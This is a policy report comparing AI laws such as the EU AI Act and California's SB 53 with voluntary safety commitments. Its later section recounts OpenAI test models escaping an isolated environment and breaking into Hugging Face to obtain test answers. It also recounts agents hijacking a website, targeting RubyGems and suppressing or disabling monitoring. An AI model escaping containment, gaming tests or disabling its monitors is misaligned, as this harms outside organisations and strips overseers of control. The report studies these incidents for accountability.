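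The Code seems to have added little to what companies tell the public. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored how well developers had documented 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories' models averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories explained more about how people may use their models (63% against 47%), but less about computing power (6% against 17%) and training data (45% against 51%), a subject on which the AI Act specifically requires companies to publish. Non-signatories may have done better on these two subjects partly because more of their models have downloadable weights, and a developer that releases weights has to document more.

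Some companies rewrote their safety frameworks with regulators in mind, but not all of the changes were improvements. Microsoft had promised to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. According to Zhu, Microsoft changed this to at least every twelve months in February 2026 and wrote in its changelog that the new schedule would "align with regulatory obligations". The Code requires a review at least once every twelve months. This is unusually direct evidence of the law's influence, because Microsoft itself gave the law as its reason, but the result was a commitment to less frequent discussions.

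xAI may have done something similar. It had set a limit on how often a deployed model could give dishonest answers on a benchmark called MASK: less than half the time. In June 2026 it replaced this figure with general criteria for judging "systemic risk", which is the AI Act's term. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, so it probably rewrote the passage for the EU, but it published no explanation. A legal minimum can become the level that companies aim for, even if they had previously promised more.

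### A year of duties without fines

Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training data. In the Commission's six-page template, companies state which public and private datasets they used, what they collected from websites, and whether they used their customers' data or text generated by other models. The summary is meant to help people such as authors and publishers find out whether a company used their work, so that they can enforce their rights.

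In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched exhaustively for public summaries of training content and had found only five by 12 January 2026. They reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. They gave top marks to the summary for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI project, and a pass to Hugging Face's. Of the five, only Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

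Small open-source teams wrote good summaries, so a lack of staff or money can't explain why OpenAI and Google didn't. The extra time allowed for older models explains some of the delay, but many major developers had released updated models since August 2025.

The better explanation is that publishing a summary of training data could give more copyright holders grounds to sue. Several developers already face copyright lawsuits, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Until August 2026, the European Commission had no power to fine a company for not publishing a summary, so a developer that expected to lose even a small lawsuit had a financial reason to wait.

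In the first five months of the EU's legal duty to publish a summary, Blankvoort and colleagues found a summary from only one of the largest developers, and it was poor. The Seoul commitments had better results without legal force, since at least seven companies announced their first safety framework around the deadline.

The two documents are too different for this to show that promises work better than laws. A company writing a safety framework could decide what to reveal, and publishing it made the company look responsible. In the summary, a company has to disclose facts that might be used against it in court. The Seoul deadline also fell at a summit that journalists were covering, while the EU's duty began on a Saturday in August with no comparable event. But the comparison still suggests that a law without penalties has the same weakness as a voluntary promise, which is that companies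 are likely to delay when complying is burdensome.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of getting them. Mondaq dates the office's first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

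In one set of requests about safety, the AI Office asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after its public release. Virkkunen said some developers of the most advanced models had received these questions. Others had not, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

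The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training-data summaries. According to Mondaq, these companies had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They had to provide the summaries and explain how they follow EU copyright rules. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but a later cash.ch report, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations' systems during tests. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, and had not found anyone in breach, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

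These requests are the clearest difference so far between the AI Act and the summit declarations, in which governments could only encourage developers to explain their safety plans. Companies that had ignored the duty to publish for a year now faced a penalty for ignoring the request as well. It is too early to say how many will publish a proper summary as a result.

The AI Office has few people to do this work. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, roughly one for every company that received a request. Each of the largest developers can afford a legal team bigger than that unit. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people if the EU's 2027 budget allows it.

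Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. The Commission also doesn't want to depend entirely on what companies tell it, so it is building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

British data protection law gives an idea of what a more established regulator can do. In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that ten large developers had made or promised changes after it examined their practices. These included clearer public information, better ways for people to exercise their data rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO got changes or promises even from Meta and DeepSeek, which did not sign the EU's Code. But it was reporting on its own success, it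 counted promises together with completed changes, and none of this concerned catastrophic risks.

### How Anthropic wrote a document for the law

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and xAI released a new version of its safety framework on 30 December, just before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhu found nine material changes in xAI's document: five new commitments, three stronger ones and one weaker one. Of xAI's four revisions, this was the only one that strengthened more commitments than it weakened. This suggests that the approaching law had some effect, although nine changes are not many.

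Other large developers kept their existing frameworks. In Zhu's collection, OpenAI's latest version dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 and again in April 2026, when Meta also revised its own. Keeping an old framework does not in itself breach SB 53, which lets a company use one that already covers what the law requires. A company could also put the missing parts in a separate document, as Anthropic did.

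Anthropic already had its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so the two documents show how a developer writes differently when a law is involved.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **First published** | September 2023 | December 2025 |
| **Latest version in Zhu's collection** | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (July 2026) |
| **How Anthropic shows changes** | Marked-up copies for five revisions, but not for the largest | A short changelog |
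| **Earlier versions** | Public | No longer on Anthropic's portal |

In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. According to Zhu, the wording is almost the same as SB 53's rule on revisions, except that Anthropic added the changelog. Given the document's name, date and wording, Anthropic almost certainly wrote it because of legislation. There is no equally clear evidence that a voluntary commitment influenced a particular text.

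EU rules, as well as California's SB 53, may have shaped Anthropic's document. Anthropic sorts the risks in it into four categories of "systemic risk", the AI Act's term. One category, harmful manipulation, is not among the catastrophic risks in SB 53. Anthropic also signed the EU's Code, so it probably wrote one document for both regulators.

The changelog also shows that a company can give a reason for a change without making its effect clear. In June 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for models that could help produce new chemical or biological weapons. It explained that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern", but not whether it was stricter or looser than the old one. Readers can't check for themselves because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the document, which it wrote to comply with the law. They can still compare every version of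 its voluntary policy.

Having two documents could also weaken SB 53, because a cautious lawyer would put only what the company is certain to do in the legally binding one and leave its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this deliberately. It moved its promises on security audits in the opposite direction, from the voluntary policy to a compliance document, without saying in the policy's announcement where they had gone. This made the promises harder to find, but also stronger if California can enforce the compliance document.

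Under SB 53, developers are also expected to address the risks from models they use only internally, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to learn about. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that the law leaves developers much discretion over what to report. Many of the paper's recommendations for better reports come from what leading developers such as Anthropic had already published.

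SB 53 has had no clear effect on how openly companies revise their frameworks. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly announce 60% of the material changes in three revisions from before the law took effect, and 67% in five revisions since. The law requires companies to explain why they changed a framework, but not to list the changes, so it gave them no strong reason to announce more of them. The two groups of revisions are also small and include different companies, one of them South Korean.

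Companies seem to have stopped replacing their frameworks without telling anyone. Zhu found nine cases, all between July 2024 and August 2025, in which a developer replaced the file online without changing its version name. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta removed words from its framework, which then no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. SB 53 would now require Meta to explain a material change like this. The law may have discouraged such edits, though they stopped four months before it took effect.

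### Why did a transparency index fall as the laws arrived?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness among AI developers, scored 13 companies on 100 pieces of information they could disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest at 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14.

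Most of the fall happened before the AI Act's duties began, so it doesn't show that the Act failed. The scores are for the companies' main models as of May 2025. The companies or the researchers wrote the reports on these models in the following weeks, and the duties for general-purpose models started only in August.

Wan and colleagues also changed the index, replacing 55 of its 100 indicators, making several others stricter and leaving only nine unchanged. They added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, which scored below average. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search for information about the other six. Mistral lost 37 points in a year when it did not submit a report, so part of its loss may be due to missing information that it would have supplied.

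Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't, even though it was among the most open companies overall. Meta's score fell 29 points, although it submitted a report in both years.

The index is more useful as a test of whether companies prepared early for the AI Act, which had become law in mid-2024. They apparently did not prepare early on training data. On average, they disclosed only 15% of the information the index covers on the size, languages and content of their data, compared with 69% on acceptable-use policies. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. This explanation is consistent with the companies' later failure to publish the summaries the EU requires.

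Wan and colleagues also found that companies that signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they said more about how people may use their models. *MÖVE* shows the same pattern. But most of the information predates the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. The signatories were probably more open to begin with, so their higher scores can't be credited to signing.

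### What businesses say influences them

The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders about which rules had influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and let them choose more than one answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
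| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Not listed | 36% |
| AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency | Not listed | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None of these | 17% | 12% |

The OECD's non-binding principles were the only international declaration on the list, and they came last among the named rules. Almost three times as many respondents chose the AI Act, although most of its duties did not yet apply. Nearly four times as many chose the GDPR, which regulators have enforced for years. The AI summits were not an option, and only 4% of respondents chose "other".

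Legal force can't be the only explanation for these results. The ISO standard and the NIST framework are both voluntary, yet each got at least twice as many answers as the OECD's principles. Both describe what a company should do in much more detail than the principles do, and a company can show its customers an ISO certificate. So the survey supports the view that companies respond to precise guidance as well as to law.

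The survey covered many regions and industries but not China. Most businesses like those surveyed use AI or build products with it, and very few train frontier models, so their answers are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google decides whether to release one. Respondents also reported only that a rule had influenced them, not what they did differently. The number who said nothing had influenced them fell, but this may be partly because the 2025 survey added two answers that proved popular.

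### Did testing, releases or security change?

There is good evidence that laws changed companies' documents, but much weaker evidence that they changed companies' conduct. Anthropic wrote a new document, Microsoft cited regulation when it changed an old one, and more than 30 companies now have to answer the AI Office's questions.

The EU's Code requires more of developers on testing than in any other area. Developers have traditionally chosen whether to let outsiders evaluate their models, and have largely controlled the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that evaluators who want access to the next model may therefore hesitate to publish bad results. The Code requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models if they can find qualified ones, and *Frontier AI Auditing* expects this to make testing more consistent. In August 2026, however, the AI Office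 was still asking developers how much access these outsiders got.

SB 53 did not stop companies from relaxing their own rules on release decisions, because it allows a company to adopt a weaker framework as long as it explains why. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause eight weeks after the law took effect. In April 2026, Meta openly changed its rule for models that reach its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the new rule allows a release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and the old rule had also told staff to work on reducing the risk.

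There is even less public evidence about security. The AI Office asked developers how they protect their models from theft but hasn't published their answers. Developers also report to regulators in confidence, so officials may already know about better tests or delayed launches that the public can't see. A court case could reveal some of this evidence, which is one reason to follow California's lawsuit against OpenAI, covered in the next section.

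## How did law and diplomacy respond when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI made its first changes within days of discovering that its models had broken into Hugging Face, before any government had taken formal action. Officials in Europe and California then used the law to demand information, and California sued. Governments and companies also agreed to four non-binding texts. One covers models still in testing, which the EU AI Act may not cover.

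### What happened and who disclosed it

In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal tests of how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of what was meant to be an isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July and called it an unprecedented cyber incident.

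Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected its models to the attack the next day. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May one of the company's teams had seen models reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the team's observation mattered.

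Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. On 30 July it disclosed the first three of the four Claude incidents mentioned earlier. The Chinese company Alibaba has had similar incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*.

OpenAI quickly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the public learned of its other incidents much later, and some were revealed by outsiders. In September, Reuters reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. Security researchers then reported that agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity on the websites of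 two US government agencies, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### What did OpenAI have to report in Europe?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which receives reports of serious incidents under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. EU officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI can't have given them much warning, because it published its statement a day after linking the attack to its models.

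The public depended on OpenAI's blog for information about the attack. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that almost everything known about the attack came from the company responsible.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems by 18 September. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of a German website. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reported on 7 September that the Commission had received a report, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only after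 journalists found out.

It isn't clear that the law required any of these reports. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it covers tests in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, but an internal prototype did most of the damage. A similar attack by prototypes alone would be easier to exclude from the reporting duty.

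The Commission takes a broader view, with one official arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the Act to cover models still in testing. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, the Act probably influenced its decision to do so, because the Act had created the AI Office and the expectation that companies would report to it.

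OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It had made wider requests to developers in August. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. More than four months after the attack, the EU had neither found a violation nor fined anyone.

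### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some influence over OpenAI because he had approved its corporate restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement on security. The agreement included an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported in early September that he had opened an investigation. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide information. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

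Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

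OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson objected that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safety measures and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

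IBTimes UK mentions no claim under SB 53, even though California passed that law specifically for companies like OpenAI. One likely reason is that careless testing doesn't break SB 53 unless the developer also violates the law's disclosure rules or the developer's own safety framework. Another is that the Hugging Face attack may not meet the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident, because it killed and injured nobody.

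Under the two older laws, California is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines under those laws are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations and fined both OpenAI entities in the lawsuit, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

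According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a private class action over the attack rely mainly on California's computer fraud law, but they also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. The state could also find evidence during its own case that OpenAI broke its safety framework, which would violate SB 53.

In February, the Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released another model, GPT-5.3 Codex. The project's founder told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law required so little.

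California is using its unfair competition claim to try to hold OpenAI legally responsible for its public assurance that it tested its models under strict controls. If the state wins, companies will have more reason to keep their voluntary promises, or to word them vaguely.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, thinks California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead a judge to order the company to monitor its agents better, and that the exchange of evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence from the public. The US Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation, but Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

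### California's auditors and proposals for stronger law

On 9 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, starting in 2029. It forbids auditors from checking their own earlier work or having interests that would compromise their objectivity. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for auditors, "independent verification organisation", with more demanding requirements.

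Neither law requires developers to have an audit. SB 813 gives them an incentive to get one, because a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm from a model, although the audit doesn't decide the case. The attack probably didn't prompt these laws, because California's legislature is unlikely to have written and passed both in the seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

The attack probably did speed them up. On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The order also asked for recommendations on four stronger measures, which Mondaq lists: placing auditors inside AI companies, having them verify companies' safety documents, creating a government-verified "kill switch", and making developers report when they lose control of a model. The reporting requirement would fill the gap in SB 53 that the attack exposed.

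California published its recommendations on 18 November, two days after suing OpenAI. They include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers for the state, according to Varona (2026). None binds developers until California makes it law.

### Four texts without legal force

The presidents and prime ministers who responded first asked for rules much stronger than the text they were signing. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 leaders signed in total, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, help verify them and bring governments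 together when models reach certain capabilities. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, and neither did Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

Eight days later, President Trump obtained the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities from six AI companies, as described in the first section. It had no deadlines until December, when the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on some. The companies must have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but says it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed them.

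On 9 November, governments and companies signed a joint text in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, which are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations. Canada noted that it was still updating its version as others joined. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI appear on neither list.

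The Paris Declaration is much more demanding for developers than the New Delhi declaration was nine months earlier. Developers commit to having ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. That commitment would have covered OpenAI's July tests, whether or not the AI Act does. Signatories also promise to share information about incidents and to publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings.

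But the shutdown promise wouldn't have solved the main problem in July, which was that OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its models were doing. It could stop them, and began to do so once it found out. The developers who signed in Paris only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring. They promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in line with their existing practices, so a company that gives evaluators little access could continue to do so.

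The last of the four texts, the Dumfries House Principles, came out in early December after two months of negotiations that began with a meeting hosted by King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises conferences on British and American relations, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Its ten principles include human control, fairness and human dignity, and its main addition is environmental protection. Developers promise to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design", but LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

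OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three texts that were open to companies. Google and Nvidia signed the White House and Dumfries texts but not the Paris text, which has the most direct promise about shutting down models in testing.

### How do the legal and voluntary responses compare?

| | Law | Texts without legal force |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed after OpenAI's announcement** | EU in contact with OpenAI from the start; California investigation after about 6 weeks and lawsuit after 17 | 9 weeks (Call for Control), 10 (White House), 16 (Paris), about 19 (Dumfries) |
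| **Reach** | EU: developers selling models there, with a possible exemption for tests. California: OpenAI in this lawsuit | Signatories only; no Chinese company among those named |
| **Detail** | Questions and allegations about particular incidents | Mostly general promises; deadlines only in the White House text |
| **Possible consequence** | EU: fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover. California: court orders, loss of profits and fines | Criticism; no stated penalty |
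| **Result by early December** | Replies to the EU under review; no ruling in California | Companies signed; the first deadline had not arrived |

The legal response was faster than the usual contrast between slow laws and quick declarations suggests, because the laws already existed. Passing a new law after July would have taken much longer, whereas the White House needed only a meeting to obtain its pledge.

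Laws also allowed officials to keep asking questions when they thought a company's answers were poor, a power that none of the four voluntary texts gives anyone. But law was slower to produce a result, and it was unclear whether it covered the most important case, an unreleased model escaping from a test. The Commission has to argue that an existing law covers internal use, which the Paris signatories could simply write into their text.

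### Which changes came before governments acted?

| Date | What companies changed | Public legal response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems, slowing its research | None |
| By 28 July | OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype most responsible | None |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed three incidents after reviewing its tests | EU in informal talks with both companies |
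| By 19 August | OpenAI halted development and testing of advanced models for two weeks | EU able to impose fines since 2 August |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report and plans for more isolated tests and closer monitoring | AI Office sending its first requests that week |
| Mid-September | OpenAI created a framework for reporting misbehaving models faster; leading labs agreed to strengthen safety | California investigating; EU warning companies about poor reporting |

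The claim of a two-week halt comes from the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), which uses AI to summarise news reports. OpenAI confirms that it delayed major training runs. If the summary is right, the company briefly stopped work on its most advanced models, which many critics doubt a developer would do voluntarily.

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to improve security, because the agents had also gained administrator access to part of its research systems. Its first changes are therefore weak evidence that either laws or declarations influenced it. Legal risk may still have played a part, since OpenAI knew that the EU would be able to fine it from 2 August and that anyone its models had harmed could sue.

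OpenAI's existing commitments shaped its investigation. The company said it would have its Safety and Security Committee oversee the work and would review the findings under its voluntary safety framework. The agreement with California had required such a committee, so the voluntary and legal influences are again hard to separate.

Law more plausibly influenced the reporting framework that OpenAI announced in September. The announcement came nine days after a Commission spokesperson warned companies that incident reports were "not just a tick-box", and while California was investigating. But OpenAI had already said in its August technical report (OpenAI, 2026) that it planned to centralise its incident response, and the security researchers' findings about RubyGems had just embarrassed it.

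None of the four new texts can have caused these changes, because the first came out on 21 September, after the changes were made. The changes also did not end the problem. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The White House deadlines will be the first chance to see whether one of the new texts changes anything.

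## Do declarations lead to laws and institutions, or take their place?

At the summits, governments started a regular scientific report on AI risks and an international network of government testing bodies, and both have lasted. The summits' effect on legislation is harder to establish. The EU's Code of Practice closely resembles the Seoul commitments, while California's SB 53 probably draws more on companies' own policies and an earlier bill. There is little evidence that promises have stopped a law from passing, but they may have limited what the laws require.

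### How safety frameworks moved from company policy into law

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic listed the safety measures required at each level of dangerous capability and promised to pause training or delay a release if those measures weren't ready. In Seoul, sixteen companies made a similar promise, and the EU and California later adopted versions of it. AGORA reproduces the Seoul text and California's SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the EU's Code.

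| | Threshold | If the risk is too high | Who receives the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul commitments (May 2024)** | Where severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | The public |
| **Code of Practice (July 2025)** | Risk tiers that "are measurable" | Proceed only if risks "are determined to be acceptable" | The AI Office |
| **SB 53 (September 2025)** | "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | Explain how risks are reviewed "as part of the decision to deploy" | The public |

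Companies that signed the Seoul commitments or the Code promised not to go ahead with a model whose risks are too high. California's SB 53 has no such rule, so on this point it is weaker than the promise companies made in Seoul sixteen months earlier.

Some of the Code's details also resemble the Seoul text. The Seoul signatories' thresholds should be "accompanied by an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon", and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025) calls for risk tiers "accompanied by a justification of how they were chosen". The Seoul signatories must explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks, and signatories of the final Code must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" such actors influence their decisions to proceed. The Code's drafters may have worked from the Seoul text,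 or both texts may have drawn on the same companies and experts.

When the EU's drafters described their sources, they cited "international approaches", which the AI Act requires them to consider, and "industry best practice", but did not name Seoul. For deciding which risks were widely recognised, they named four international documents as examples, including the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct but not the Seoul commitments. The statement they published with the final safety chapter did not mention Seoul either.

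In the findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, California's legislators credited the companies, calling their frameworks "an industry best practice". *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All four had made promises to the White House in 2023 and others in Seoul, and the press release doesn't specify which of these the bill codifies.

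The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists three inspirations for the bill: the EU AI Act, a report by experts Governor Newsom appointed, and SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and it already required developers to write safety protocols. California would therefore probably have considered requiring safety protocols without Seoul.

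The Seoul summit probably made safety frameworks more common, which made it easier to call them an industry practice when California's legislators debated SB 53 in 2025.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the Seoul commitments with the EU's Code, six state bills and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a published framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. CSIS attributes this to "coevolution", in which the same companies, experts and campaign groups helped shape many of the texts. For example, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the Californian experts' report. CSIS also points to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, whose computing threshold most of the state bills adopted.

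If CSIS is right, it makes little sense to credit one summit with the laws that followed. The idea of a safety framework had several routes into legislation and would probably have reached it without the Seoul summit.

### A report that legislators used

The *International AI Safety Report* has a clearer origin, because governments at Bletchley asked for it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The report doesn't recommend specific policies.

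Officials in the EU and California have used the report in making rules. When the EU's drafters explained how they chose the risks that companies must assess, they named four documents, including an interim version of the report. In California, the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 used the 2025 edition's three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It also quoted the report on the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce useless rules but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

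This is good evidence that a summit influenced what legislators read, though its influence on what they enacted is less certain. SB 53 leaves out most of the systemic risks in the report, such as job losses and market concentration, and the legislators also had their own state's expert report. Bengio led one of the Code's working groups, so his views could have reached the EU's drafters even without the report commissioned at Bletchley.

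### Did summits or national budgets create the AI safety institutes?

National governments created the British and American institutes, but the summit affected the timing. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, before announcing the Bletchley summit, and the taskforce grew into the AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute a week before the summit, and the United States announced its own during it, Silicon Republic reported. Martha Bennett, an analyst at Forrester, said at the time that anyone hoping for a new global research body would be disappointed, because countries were concentrating on national efforts.

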